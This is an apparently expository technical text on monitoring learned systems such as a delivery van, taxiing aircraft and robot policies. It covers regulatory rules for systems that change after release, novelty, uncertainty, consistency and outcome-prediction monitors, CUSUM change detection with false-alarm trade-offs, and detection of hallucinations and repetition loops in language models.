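Regulators rely mainly on approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device describe future changes before it sells the device. The current final guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, which covers an earlier version, a plan describes the intended modifications, sets out how the maker will develop, validate and implement them, and assesses their impact. The maker can then make each covered change without a new marketing application, though other modifications may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The guidance is not legally enforceable, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes.

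The European Union's AI Act makes a similar test law. In the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change, after a system is on the market or in service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the system's intended purpose. A substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new assessment. If a high-risk system continues to learn in operation, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the initial assessment.

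It is still unclear how precisely providers must describe those bounds. Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, but *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a June report from the think tank CERRE, describes them as still in development. Providers have some time because the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that became applicable on 27 July 2026 according to Mayer Brown (2026), postponed the high-risk rules. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for systems classified by their use and 2 August 2028 for those that fall under product regulation.

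Aviation is the strictest of the three. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article, EASA states that the proposal does not permit continuous or online learning during operations in certified environments. Developers train the model offline and introduce updates through a controlled, documented process, and in-service monitoring checks for deviations. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses.

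In June, EASA (2026) published a draft concept paper that widens the range of techniques the agency considers to include reinforcement learning and advanced automation, including operations with no human present. Adding reinforcement learning does not by itself permit learning in flight, because a developer can train a system this way and freeze it before take-off. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists data drift and declining performance after deployment among the things regulators should ask about.

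A control chart measures how far or how fast behaviour has moved. Under all three regimes, the test is whether someone planned the change and checked it, which a chart cannot determine. This is easiest to establish when changes arrive as new versions. It is harder for an agent like those in the simulation, whose behaviour changes whenever it stores another answer. There is no update for a reviewer to approve, so the provider would have to limit what the agent may store and how far its behaviour may move as a result.

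## What a monitor measures

The number chosen for a control chart largely determines how early the monitor can raise an alarm and which problems it will miss. Monitors for learned systems use five kinds of signal, and the van's tilted camera would affect each of them differently.

| Signal | What goes in | What the monitor computes | With the tilted camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty of inputs | Images, or features that a network extracts from them | Distance from the training data | May rise as soon as the camera tilts, because the horizon slopes |
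| The model's own uncertainty | Several answers to the same image | How much the answers differ | Stays low if all the answers are wrong in the same way |
| Consistency among outputs | Estimates from two sensors, or two successive plans | The gap between them | Camera and radar place the lane 40 cm apart |
| Predicted outcome | Recent outputs, positions and conditions | The chance of a failure in the next few seconds | The forecast path crosses the centre line |
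| Explicit rules | Measured position, speed and distances | The margin to a written limit | The van crosses the line |

### Novelty of inputs

A novelty detector compares each new input with the system's training data, so it needs no examples of failure. Researchers usually call this out-of-distribution detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a traffic-sign detector built for Europe to show that an input can be new in more than one sense. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain, the conditions for which the makers designed the vehicle. A rare European sign is inside that domain, but the training set may contain too few pictures of it. The network may also fail to learn a sign that the training set covers. A detector that measures distance from the training data can flag the Chinese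 sign and perhaps the rare one, but it will miss errors on the sign that the network failed to learn, because that sign isn't new.

Comparing images pixel by pixel works poorly, since a small shift of the camera changes nearly every pixel. Monitors therefore often compare features, the numbers that a network computes from an image on the way to its answer. Let $z$ be the list of features for the current image, $\mu$ the average list over the training data, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

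$$D^2(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu).$$

The inverse matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes a departure count for more in directions in which the training data hardly vary. Suppose there are only two features, the brightness of the scene, $a$, and the sharpness of its shadows, $b$, each scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They usually rise and fall together, with a correlation $\rho$ of 0.9. The formula then becomes

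$$D^2 = \frac{a^2 - 2\rho ab + b^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

On a very sunny day, both features might equal 2, which gives $D^2 = 0.8/0.19 \approx 4.2$. In sunlit fog, the scene is just as bright but the shadows are faint, so the values are 2 and −2, and $D^2 = 15.2/0.19 = 80$. Each feature is equally far from average in both scenes, so only their combination makes the foggy scene unusual. If the features follow a bell-shaped distribution, about one training image in eight has a $D^2$ at least as high as the sunny scene's, and practically none has one as high as the foggy scene's.

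The Mahalanobis distance treats the training data as a single cloud. If the makers recorded half of the van's data by day and half at night, the centre of the cloud is something like twilight, and twilight will get a low score even if nobody recorded any. Nearest-neighbour cosine similarity avoids this by comparing the input with each training example $z_i$ separately and keeping the best match:

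$$s(z) = \max_i \frac{z \cdot z_i}{\lVert z \rVert \, \lVert z_i \rVert}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of features. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so $1 - s(z)$ can serve as the novelty score. The monitor has to store and search the examples. One strange recording in the training set also gives similar recordings a low novelty score. The measure ignores the overall size of the features, so it misses a change that weakens all of them by the same proportion.

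Reconstruction error is another way to measure novelty. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. Engineers train it on ordinary images, so it tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The novelty score is the difference between the original image and the rebuilt one. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, list several driving monitors that work this way. If the score is the total error over the whole image, an unusual cloud can add more to it than a child at the kerb.

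All these detectors can raise an alarm on the first unfamiliar image, before the system has made any mistake. But they miss mistakes on familiar inputs, and they flag many harmless inputs. Sharifi and colleagues give the example of a car that mistakes an unfamiliar horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance from it.

### The model's own uncertainty

A network that sorts images into classes gives each class a probability, and the simplest uncertainty signal is a low probability for the most likely class. This signal requires no extra computation, but networks often assign a high probability to the wrong class.

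A more careful method is to measure disagreement within an ensemble. Engineers train several copies of a network from different random starting weights and give each copy the same image. Training pushes the copies towards the same answers on images like those in the training set. On other images nothing forces them to agree, so a wide spread of answers suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. The copies may still all give the same wrong answer, because they usually learn from the same data.

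*Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023) tests an ensemble of five versions of TaxiNet, a network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's position from a camera on its wing. It compares the networks' disagreement with a map of the positions from which the aircraft would leave the runway. In one region of the map, all five networks gave similar but wrong estimates, so the method mislabelled those positions as safe. Near the middle, the networks disagreed, and the method flagged positions that were safe.

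Some robot policies (programs that choose a robot's actions) can produce an uncertainty signal without an ensemble. Vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, and output movements. Many of them generate a movement by refining random noise, so a monitor can run the model repeatedly on the same scene and measure how much the proposed movements vary. However, the movements will also vary widely when nothing is wrong if the robot has two equally good options, such as two cups it could reach for.

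Repeated sampling also takes time. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) found that methods needing 32 samples per decision could not keep up with a moving robot and had to be evaluated on recordings. An uncertainty score could in principle warn as early as a novelty score, but not if the robot has to wait for it. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) notes more generally that a safety check can add enough delay to make a correct decision useless.

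### Consistency among outputs

A consistency monitor compares two outputs that should agree, such as lane estimates from the camera and the radar. It does not need the correct answer or a record of normal behaviour, but someone still has to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

A single robot policy can provide both outputs. Many vision-language-action models plan a chunk of several movements, carry out the first few, then plan again, so the unused end of the old plan covers the same moments as the start of the new one. Seligmann and colleagues measure the average gap between the two plans and divide it by how far the robot's hand is about to move, because a two-centimetre disagreement matters more in slow, precise work than in a fast swing. A robot that is working normally sometimes changes its plan, so they smooth the score by giving each new value a weight of one tenth. After a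 sudden jump in disagreement, the smoothed score takes seven rounds of planning to get halfway to its new level. The signal is therefore slower than a novelty score, and it cannot respond until the policy has started to behave erratically.

They combined this score with a Mahalanobis distance computed from the features in the policy's last layer. They started from the same random noise each time so that only the robot's observations could change the score. They calculated a distance for each planned movement and used the largest. The tests covered six tasks on real robots, with roughly 80 runs of each policy, and a large simulated benchmark. The policies were π0.5, with 3.6 billion weights, and X-VLA, with 0.9 billion.

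The main measure combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of failures that raise an alarm) across all alarm thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1. On a kitchen task with π0.5, consistency scored 0.99 and distance 0.62. On a drawer task with X-VLA, distance scored 0.90 and consistency 0.83. Consistency worked best when the robot made rapid, jerky movements in unfamiliar situations. Distance tended to do better when the robot kept repeating a failed action or fell back on movements unrelated to the scene.

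Seligmann and colleagues raise an alarm if either score passes its limit, and argue that only the combination is reliable across tasks. Their results support the narrower claim that the distance score mainly makes detection earlier, and mainly for one of the models. In the 12 pairings of a real task with a model, consistency alone beat the combination in five, lost in four and tied in three. In simulation, adding distance improved X-VLA's average on a combined measure of earliness and precision from 0.27 to 0.18 (lower is better), while π0.5's went from 0.46 to 0.47.

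The combined monitor adds little delay. It lengthened each round of planning from 136 to 139 milliseconds for X-VLA and from 77 to 78 milliseconds for π0.5. But it can miss any failure in which the robot behaves smoothly in a familiar scene. Seligmann and colleagues give the examples of a robot that confidently stops and one that ignores its instruction.

### Predicted outcome of the whole system

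Novelty, uncertainty and consistency all describe a single component, whereas an outcome predictor estimates whether the whole system, including its controller and surroundings, is heading for failure. Two earlier studies of taxiing aircraft show different ways to build such a predictor.

Gupta and colleagues simulated a Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second. TaxiNet estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading, and a simple formula turned these estimates into steering. The researchers defined failure as leaving the runway and first computed the backward reachable tube, the set of all starting states from which the aircraft, steered this way, would leave the runway within eight seconds. To do this, they laid a grid of about a million points over sideways position, position along the runway and heading. At each point, a flight simulator drew the camera's view and the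 controller produced a steering command.

They repeated the calculation for two times of day, two cloud conditions and three runways. From each of the 12 combinations they drew 20,000 images, and labelled an image anomalous if its state lay inside the tube. They then trained a neural network to predict the label from the image alone, so the monitor needed only the camera in service.

The researchers tested the monitor at a new time of day on the three familiar runways and on runways at two new airports, San Francisco and Newark. Recall ranged from 90 to 97 per cent and accuracy from 90 to 98 per cent, with the lowest figures at San Francisco. The monitor had learned some useful distinctions. For example, it flagged a view close to the runway's edge by day but correctly passed a similar view at night, because the runway lights helped TaxiNet locate the aircraft.

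The study also shows that the size of a component's error is a poor substitute for the outcome. The aircraft stayed on the runway from some positions where TaxiNet's estimate was badly wrong, and steered off it from others where the error was small. Changing the error limit did not remove the mismatch.

Most of the monitor's mistakes lay near the edge of the tube, where two almost identical views can lead to different outcomes. An aircraft that starts outside the tube enters it with eight seconds left on the runway, so mistakes at the edge take away the earliest part of the warning time.

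Each time the monitor flagged an image, the aircraft slowed by 0.01 metres per second. In one test case, this reduced the share of starting states that led to failure from 25.75 to 18.24 per cent. Most of the failures remained, perhaps partly because the braking was so gentle. The system processed 25 images a second, so eight seconds of continuous alarms would slow the aircraft only from 5 to 3 metres per second.

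Sharifi and colleagues forecast a number instead of classifying an image. For the rule that an aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the centreline, they define a safety metric

$$y_t = |c_t| - 5,$$

where $c_t$ is the true distance from the centreline in metres at time $t$. The aircraft breaks the rule when $y_t$ reaches zero. The forecaster takes in recent values of $y$, the network's recent outputs, and fixed conditions such as cloud cover. It returns a probability distribution for $y$ at each of the next few seconds. The monitor predicts a violation if a chosen percentile of that distribution reaches zero at any of them. With the 99.5th percentile, an estimated chance of 0.5 per cent is enough.

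This method needs no access to the inside of the network, which suits a company that buys the network from a supplier. The researchers trained four kinds of forecaster on 1,996 simulated taxi runs of about 200 seconds each, using TinyTaxiNet, an open-source relative of TaxiNet. They did the same with 175 short episodes from a simulated self-driving car. They looked three seconds ahead, their figure for the minimum time that a person needs to take over. The most accurate forecaster overall, a Temporal Fusion Transformer, gave these results:

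| Rule | Precision, median forecast | Recall, median forecast | Precision, 99.5th percentile | Recall, 99.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft within 5 m of the centreline | 0.993 | 0.985 | 0.924 | 1.000 |
| Aircraft within 5° of the runway's direction | 0.804 | 0.618 | 0.308 | 0.932 |
| Car within 5 m of the centre of the track | 0.880 | 0.627 | 0.605 | 0.985 |

The cautious percentile detects far more violations of the heading rule, but about seven in ten of its alarms are false. The best overall accuracy fell when the researchers predicted 12 seconds ahead instead of three.

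The nearly perfect result for the centreline probably overstates the monitor's value as an early warning. In many of the simulations, TinyTaxiNet mistook an imaginary line more than 5 metres to one side for the centreline, and the aircraft kept following it. It is much easier to predict that such a violation will continue than that one will start. The test data also came from later in the same runs as the training data, whereas Gupta and colleagues tested on new airports. In addition, 52 per cent of the taxi runs had at least one centreline violation in their test portion. Violations would be rarer in ordinary service, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

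Researchers have since applied outcome prediction to vision-language-action models. The taxiing aircraft had three state variables, but a robot arm in a cluttered kitchen has far too many for a grid, so researchers run the robot on many tasks, label the runs that fail and train a detector on the policy's internal features. SAFE, a 2025 detector, labels every moment of a failed run as a failure.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, argue that training a detector on whole failed runs teaches it to recognise a robot that has already dropped the cup, when it needs to recognise one that is about to. They marked the moment of failure in each failed run, defined as an obvious mistake or a stall that calls for someone to step in, and trained only on what came earlier. Their data cover 3,180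 runs from 228 simulated tasks and eight real ones. On unseen tasks, their detector improved on the best earlier learned detector by up to 30 per cent on their measure of early detection. It takes less than a millisecond per step and also predicts which of ten kinds of failure is coming, such as a bad grasp.

The two robot papers measure earliness differently. Podolinsky and colleagues count a detection as early only if it comes no later than the marked moment of failure. Seligmann and colleagues consider any such moment arbitrary when a robot may drop a block and try again, so they time alarms as a fraction of the whole run. Their method avoids having to decide when the failure occurred, but an alarm that comes after the damage can still score well. For a robot that handles glass or works near people, timing alarms against the marked moment seems better.

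### Explicit rules

A rule monitor computes the margin between measured quantities and a written limit. The safety metric $y_t$ is such a margin. Without the forecasting step, the monitor simply raises an alarm when $y_t$ reaches zero, which takes almost no computation.

How early a monitor warns depends on what its rule limits. If the rule forbids a van to cross the centre line, the alarm comes at the crossing, when oncoming traffic may already be close. Moving the limit half a metre into the van's own lane gives an earlier alarm, but also false alarms whenever the van pulls out to pass a parked car. A rule that limits speed beside parked cars gives an earlier warning, because the van breaks it before any child steps out.

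A monitor must not take its measurements from the component it is checking. When TinyTaxiNet followed its imaginary line, its output placed the aircraft near the centreline, so a 5-metre rule applied to that output would have raised no alarm. The same rule would have caught the error if applied to the aircraft's satellite position. Rules also miss any anomaly that nobody specified in advance.

### Harmless novelty and failures that nobody simulated

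The main dispute is between novelty detectors, which can be trained without examples of failures, and outcome predictors, which need them. If the van meets something new on 50 of 1,000 trips, and one of those 50 would end in a failure, a perfect novelty detector raises 50 alarms, 49 of them unnecessary. An outcome predictor might catch 90 per cent of the failures that resemble its training examples and 10 per cent of the rest. It would then catch 90 per cent of all failures if the makers' simulations covered every kind, but only 50 per cent if they covered the kinds behind half of the failures on the road. Its test results would not show which of these was the case.

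The case for predicting outcomes is strong in principle, but neither taxiing study fully tests it. Gupta and colleagues compared their monitor with prediction error and with an ensemble, and Sharifi and colleagues compared forecasters with one another. Neither study included a detector that measures how new an image is. The studies do show that a component's mistakes differ from the system's failures, which counts against any monitor that detects only mistakes.

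What a monitor learns about failures carries over only partly to new conditions. At San Francisco and Newark, where the runways were new to it, the taxiing monitor still had a recall of 90 to 96 per cent. But one test runway had yellow lines, which none of the training runways had. The lines confused TaxiNet, and the monitor predicted the resulting failures poorly. Podolinsky and colleagues found a similar weakness when they set alarm limits to guarantee a maximum rate of false alarms. On familiar tasks the guarantee held in every run of the experiment that they could certify. On unseen tasks it held in only 40 to 86 per cent of such runs, compared with 0 to 21 per cent for earlier detectors.

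A novelty detector is meant for cases like the yellow lines. It could sensibly be used to check whether current conditions resemble the outcome predictor's training data. The van would rely on the forecast on a familiar street, ignoring harmless oddities. If the street were unfamiliar, it would slow down and treat a forecast of a safe outcome as weak evidence. This would keep most of the 49 unnecessary alarms from becoming emergency stops, but it can't help with a failure that looks familiar and was absent from the simulations.

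Both kinds of monitor refer to a particular version of the system, so learning can make them outdated. When Gupta and colleagues retrained TaxiNet on the anomalous images, the set of failing states changed, and the aircraft stayed on the runway from a starting point that had led to failure with the old version. A monitor trained on the old version's failures could raise a false alarm there. Novelty scores based on a policy's internal features need new averages and covariances whenever its weights change. For one stacking task, Seligmann and colleagues needed about an hour to collect the features and three minutes to compute the statistics. That would be practical for a new version each month, but not for a van whose weights change on every trip. A limit on the van's measured speed needs no update when the network changes.

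## Setting the alarm: false alarms against delay

Any monitor that computes an anomaly score needs a threshold above which it sounds the alarm. The simplest way to set one requires only recordings of healthy operation. Engineers set the threshold at a quantile of the healthy scores, for example the value that 99 per cent of them stay below. They then know in advance that the monitor will falsely flag about 1 per cent of healthy readings, as long as conditions stay as they were in the recordings.

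The delivery van takes ten readings a second, or 36,000 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means 360 false flags an hour. If the van pulled over for every flag, it would stop every ten seconds on average.

Engineers can raise the threshold, but real faults then take longer to detect. Suppose the score is the gap between the camera's and the radar's estimates of the lane. Radar locates lanes only roughly, so individual readings of the gap scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 40 centimetres. The tilted camera places the lane 40 centimetres too far left, which shifts the average gap by one standard deviation. If the readings are independent and follow a bell curve, a threshold of 4.03 standard deviations gives one false alarm an hour. With the camera tilted, only about one reading in 820 exceeds that threshold, so the alarm takes 82 seconds on average.

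A single bad reading is also a poor reason to stop. In *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, Kaakai and Raffi (2023) point out that learned models rarely exceed 99 per cent accuracy, so about one output in 100 is wrong. In their industrial experience, isolated errors seldom lead directly to a hazard, because engineers design systems so that no single failure can cause one. Kaakai and Raffi worry more about persistent errors, since another part of the system may fail in the meantime. To detect persistent errors, a monitor has to combine evidence from many readings.

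### The CUSUM test

E. S. Page published the standard way to combine it, the cumulative sum or CUSUM test, in 1954. It starts by converting each reading $x$ into a log-likelihood ratio,

$$\ell(x) = \ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)},$$

where $f_0$ is the probability density of readings from a healthy van and $f_1$ the density with the camera tilted. The ratio is positive if the reading is more typical of a tilted camera, and negative if it is more typical of a healthy one. For two bell curves one standard deviation apart, with $x$ measured in standard deviations, it simplifies to $\ell(x) = x - \tfrac12$.

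The monitor then keeps a running sum of these values and resets it to zero whenever it would become negative:

$$W_n = \max\bigl(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(x_n)\bigr), \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

It raises an alarm when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $b$. For example, the readings 0.3, −0.8, 1.6, 0.9 and 1.4 contribute −0.2, −1.3, 1.1, 0.4 and 0.9, so the sum goes 0, 0, 1.1, 1.5, 2.4. All five readings are far below 4.03, but the last three together are starting to provide evidence of a change.

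The reset matters because each healthy reading lowers the sum by half a unit on average. Without the reset, an hour of normal driving would take the sum to about −18,000, and a fault would take another hour to bring it back to zero.

When the camera tilts, the average contribution changes from −0.5 to +0.5. The +0.5 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, written $D$, which measures the average evidence of the fault per reading. For two bell curves of equal width whose means differ by $\delta$ standard deviations, $D = \delta^2/2$.

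### The price of fewer false alarms

The average run length to false alarm, $\gamma$, is the mean number of readings before an alarm if no fault ever occurs. At ten readings a second, one false alarm an hour corresponds to $\gamma = 36{,}000$.

Delay is harder to define, because it depends on the sum when the fault begins. If random variation has already raised the sum, the alarm comes sooner. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging a test by its worst-case mean delay, which assumes the least favourable moment for the fault and the least favourable readings before it. For CUSUM, the worst case is a fault that begins when the sum is at zero.

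Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of the theory, give the central result. When false alarms are rare, the smallest achievable worst-case mean delay is approximately

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{D}$$

readings, and CUSUM achieves it. A threshold of $b = \ln\gamma$ guarantees an average run length of at least $\gamma$, as *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes in using the test to decide when a language model has reasoned for long enough. After the fault begins, the sum climbs by $D$ per reading on average, so it needs about $\ln\gamma / D$ readings to reach the threshold.

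Lorden proved that CUSUM is optimal in this approximate sense. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, credit George Moustakides and Ya'acov Ritov with showing that it is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion. These results assume that the readings are independent, that engineers know both distributions, and that the change is abrupt and lasting. The formula is only a first-order approximation and omits a roughly constant number of readings.

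For the van, $D = 0.5$. Allowing one false alarm an hour gives a delay of $\ln(36{,}000)/0.5 \approx 21$ readings, or 2.1 seconds. Allowing one every 1,000 hours gives $\ln(36{,}000{,}000)/0.5 \approx 35$ readings, or 3.5 seconds. A more exact calculation shortens both delays by a few tenths of a second.

| Average time between false alarms | Single-reading threshold | Mean delay | CUSUM threshold | Mean delay |
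|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4.03 standard deviations | 82 seconds | 10.5 | 2.1 seconds |
| 1,000 hours | 5.43 standard deviations | About 6 hours | 17.4 | 3.5 seconds |

With CUSUM, the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the run length, so each tenfold cut in false alarms adds a little under half a second to the van's delay. Cutting false alarms a thousandfold with a single-reading threshold makes the monitor useless against this fault.

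The single-reading threshold is still useful because, as Xie and colleagues note, it gives the best chance of detecting a change on the first reading. If the camera came off its mount and the gap jumped by six standard deviations, about 98 per cent of single readings would exceed the 4.03 threshold, so the van could sensibly run both tests.

### How many alarms are real

A false alarm rate means little unless it is compared with the rate of real hazards. Suppose the van meets one real hazard in 10,000 hours of driving. If the monitor raises one false alarm an hour, there are 10,000 false alarms for each real hazard. Reducing the rate to one in 1,000 hours leaves ten false alarms per hazard, so only one alarm in 11 is genuine even if the monitor catches every hazard. To make half the alarms genuine, the engineers would have to accept a delay of about 3.9 seconds.

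Kaakai and Raffi describe a milder version of this problem at Renault, where a monitor flags blurred or badly lit photographs of welds before a neural network classifies them. In an independent test on 11,000 images, the monitor caught 90 to 100 per cent of the bad images, depending on the defect, and 68 to 79 per cent of its alarms were correct. They consider that too many false alarms. As with the taxiing aircraft, the share of alarms that are false will be larger in service if bad images are rarer there than in the test.

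A fleet of 1,000 vans, each driving eight hours a day, would produce 8,000 false alarms a day at a rate of one per hour of driving. If an operator needs five minutes to check each one, checking them all would take 667 hours. At one per 1,000 hours, the fleet would produce eight false alarms a day, which would take 40 minutes to check. People who have checked thousands of alarms without finding anything have good reason to check the next one less carefully, and a genuine alarm may look no different from the false ones. Kaakai and Raffi raise a similar concern about Renault's weld inspectors, whose attention is likely to fall because nearly every weld is good.

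False alarms also reduce availability, the share of time for which a system can do its job. If the van stops for five minutes at each alarm, one false alarm per hour of driving takes up about 8 per cent of its working time. Stopping also carries some risk, especially in traffic. The engineers therefore have both commercial and safety reasons to reduce false alarms, but whether they can accept a delay of 3.5 seconds instead of 2.1 depends on the time to harm.

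### Correlated readings

The example assumes that each reading is independent of the last, which is rarely true when a sensor takes ten a second. A worn lane marking might distort a camera's readings for two seconds, or 20 readings in a row. CUSUM would treat these as 20 separate pieces of evidence when they are closer to one. Polunchenko and Raghavan report that many researchers have found standard control charts seriously misleading on correlated data.

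Engineers can correct for correlation if they know its form. When only the average shifts, they can predict each reading from the previous one, subtract the prediction and run CUSUM on what remains. This restores the false alarm rate but does not recover the lost evidence. If consecutive readings have a correlation of 0.9, and each depends on earlier readings only through the one just before it, a reading carries about a nineteenth of the evidence that an independent one would. At one false alarm an hour, the first-order delay rises from 2.1 seconds to about 40. Taking 100 readings a second would hardly help, because consecutive readings would be even more alike.

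Correlation also slows charts of single samples. *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Shewhart-RZ Control Chart* (2021) calculates detection times for a chart of the ratio between two measurements. In one case, with an average of 200 samples between false alarms, the chart took 4.0 samples to detect a 1 per cent fall in the ratio when the correlation was 0.1 and 7.2 when it was 0.7.

Engineers can also set the threshold without modelling the correlation. They record many healthy trips, note the highest value the sum reaches on each, and use a quantile of those maxima as the threshold. With the 99th percentile, about one healthy trip in 100 will raise an alarm, however strongly the readings within a trip depend on each other. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a language-model monitor, E-valuator, that sets its threshold this way from successful runs, with a margin for the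 limited sample.

This method needs a lot of data when the permitted rate is low. If trips last half an hour, one false alarm in 1,000 hours means one in 2,000 trips. The maker would need several thousand healthy trips to estimate that quantile, and would have to collect them again after any update that changed the scores.

### Unknown, slow and intermittent faults

CUSUM also requires engineers to specify the fault's effect in advance. The van's test is designed for a shift of one standard deviation. If the camera tilts half as far, the average contribution to the sum is zero, and the sum reaches 10.5 only by chance, which takes more than ten seconds on average. If the tilt is even smaller, the sum tends to fall back to zero, and the alarm can take minutes.

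The generalised likelihood ratio test handles this by searching every possible starting time and size of shift for the combination that best fits the readings. Xie and colleagues note that its result usually can't be updated from the previous value alone, so engineers limit the search to a recent window. Running three CUSUM tests side by side, for a small, a medium and a large shift, takes less computation. If the allowance of false alarms is split equally among them, each threshold must rise by $\ln 3$, which adds about 0.2 seconds to the van's original delay.

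A fault that develops slowly delays the alarm in a different way. Suppose the bolt works loose gradually and the lane error grows by 4 centimetres (a tenth of a standard deviation) a second. For the first five seconds, the average contribution to the sum is still negative. Ignoring noise, the alarm comes after about 9.6 seconds, when the error has reached 38 centimetres. This assumes a fixed reference; a moving baseline could absorb part of the drift and delay the alarm further.

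The test can miss an intermittent fault. If the camera alternates between one second tilted and one second in place, the sum gains about five units and then loses them. It may never reach 10.5, although the van has the wrong lane position half the time. Lowering the threshold to five would bring back dozens of false alarms an hour. Engineers could instead count how often the sum passes a low level during a trip and compare that with the count from healthy trips, but this would reveal the pattern only after several episodes.

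### Latency at fixed false-positive rates

Few evaluations of anomaly detectors measure delay. Puccetti and Ceccarelli (2024), in *Detection Latencies of Anomaly Detectors*, propose fixing a false-positive rate, then measuring how many attacks or errors a detector flags at least once and how long it takes to flag them. They tested five detectors on two sets of recordings. ROSpace contains cyberattacks on an embedded system for managing public transport, and Arancino contains errors that engineers injected into a small networked device.

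With the false-positive rate limited to 0.01, the best detector on ROSpace flagged 99.1 per cent of the readings taken during attacks but caught only half of the attack sequences. Some flooding attacks contained hundreds of thousands of readings each, so those attacks largely determined the first figure. For one type of error on Arancino, the same detector flagged only 31.3 per cent of the anomalous readings but caught 84.4 per cent of the sequences. One correct flag is enough to start a response, so the share of sequences caught is the more useful figure for a fail-safe system.

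Allowing more false positives generally reduced the average latency, but a more sensitive detector sometimes caught additional attacks late in their course, which raised the average. A short average latency can therefore mean that a detector misses the difficult cases, so engineers need to consider it together with the share of sequences caught.

The exact figures don't transfer easily to other systems. The paper defines the false-positive rate as the share of alarms that are false, rather than the usual share of normal readings that raise an alarm. The two can differ greatly, especially as 78 per cent of the original ROSpace readings came from attacks. The researchers also lengthened the Arancino errors by copying anomalous readings, so the delays for that dataset are not real times.

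### Change detection in language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a monitor can treat the text as a stream of readings. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) applied the theory to hallucinations, defined here as passages that human annotators marked as unfaithful to the source material. The test set held 2,700 generated texts, 943 of which contained at least one hallucination, and the detectors received 33 measurements for each token.

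Itkin estimated a KL divergence of 3.5 per token. With an average of 100 tokens between false alarms, the formula gives a minimum delay of $\ln(100)/3.5 \approx 1.3$ tokens. The fastest detector, a neural network combined with CUSUM, took 11.5 tokens and caught only 24 per cent of the hallucinations. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the text, the detectors' average delays rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. The average hallucinated passage was about 11 tokens long, so even a successful alarm often came around its end.

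Most of the shortfall came from the network's score, which reduced the 33 measurements to one number and kept less than a quarter of the estimated evidence. Replacing a simple linear score with a better one cut the delay by 12.9 tokens, and accumulating the better score over time cut it by another 4.5. These results come from one dataset, and the 1.3-token minimum is probably too low because it assumes independent readings.

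This experiment also allowed a high rate of false alarms. The texts averaged about 120 tokens, so one false alarm per 100 tokens means more than one per clean text. Itkin calculates that a detector would need a rate of about one per 10,000 tokens to limit false alarms to 1 per cent of clean texts.

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, instead set their threshold by whole responses, so that at most 5 per cent of healthy responses in the calibration data raised an alarm. They studied loops in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. Only a few per cent of responses failed in this way, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been highly accurate. A rule that flagged only the last token of a response at the length limit separated failed from healthy responses almost perfectly, though it could never give advance warning.

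The researchers then timed each monitor's first alarm against the start of the loop. The monitors were probes, which are simple formulas applied to a model's internal activity. On two models, Apertus and Llama, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop began, but on Mistral it came after. Probes that scored equally well on the standard measure of classification differed greatly in how much warning they gave. On Apertus, choosing by that measure would have selected a probe that gave less warning.

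Longer interactions make readings more dependent on one another. Xie (2026), who also co-wrote the 2021 survey, argues in the position paper *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that users adapt their prompts to earlier answers, so a monitor should look for changes in behaviour given the history of the interaction. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) averages its measurements over 20 turns of a dialogue, which smooths out noise but prevents any alarm before the twentieth measurement. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM to agents, adding up how surprising several separate signals are.

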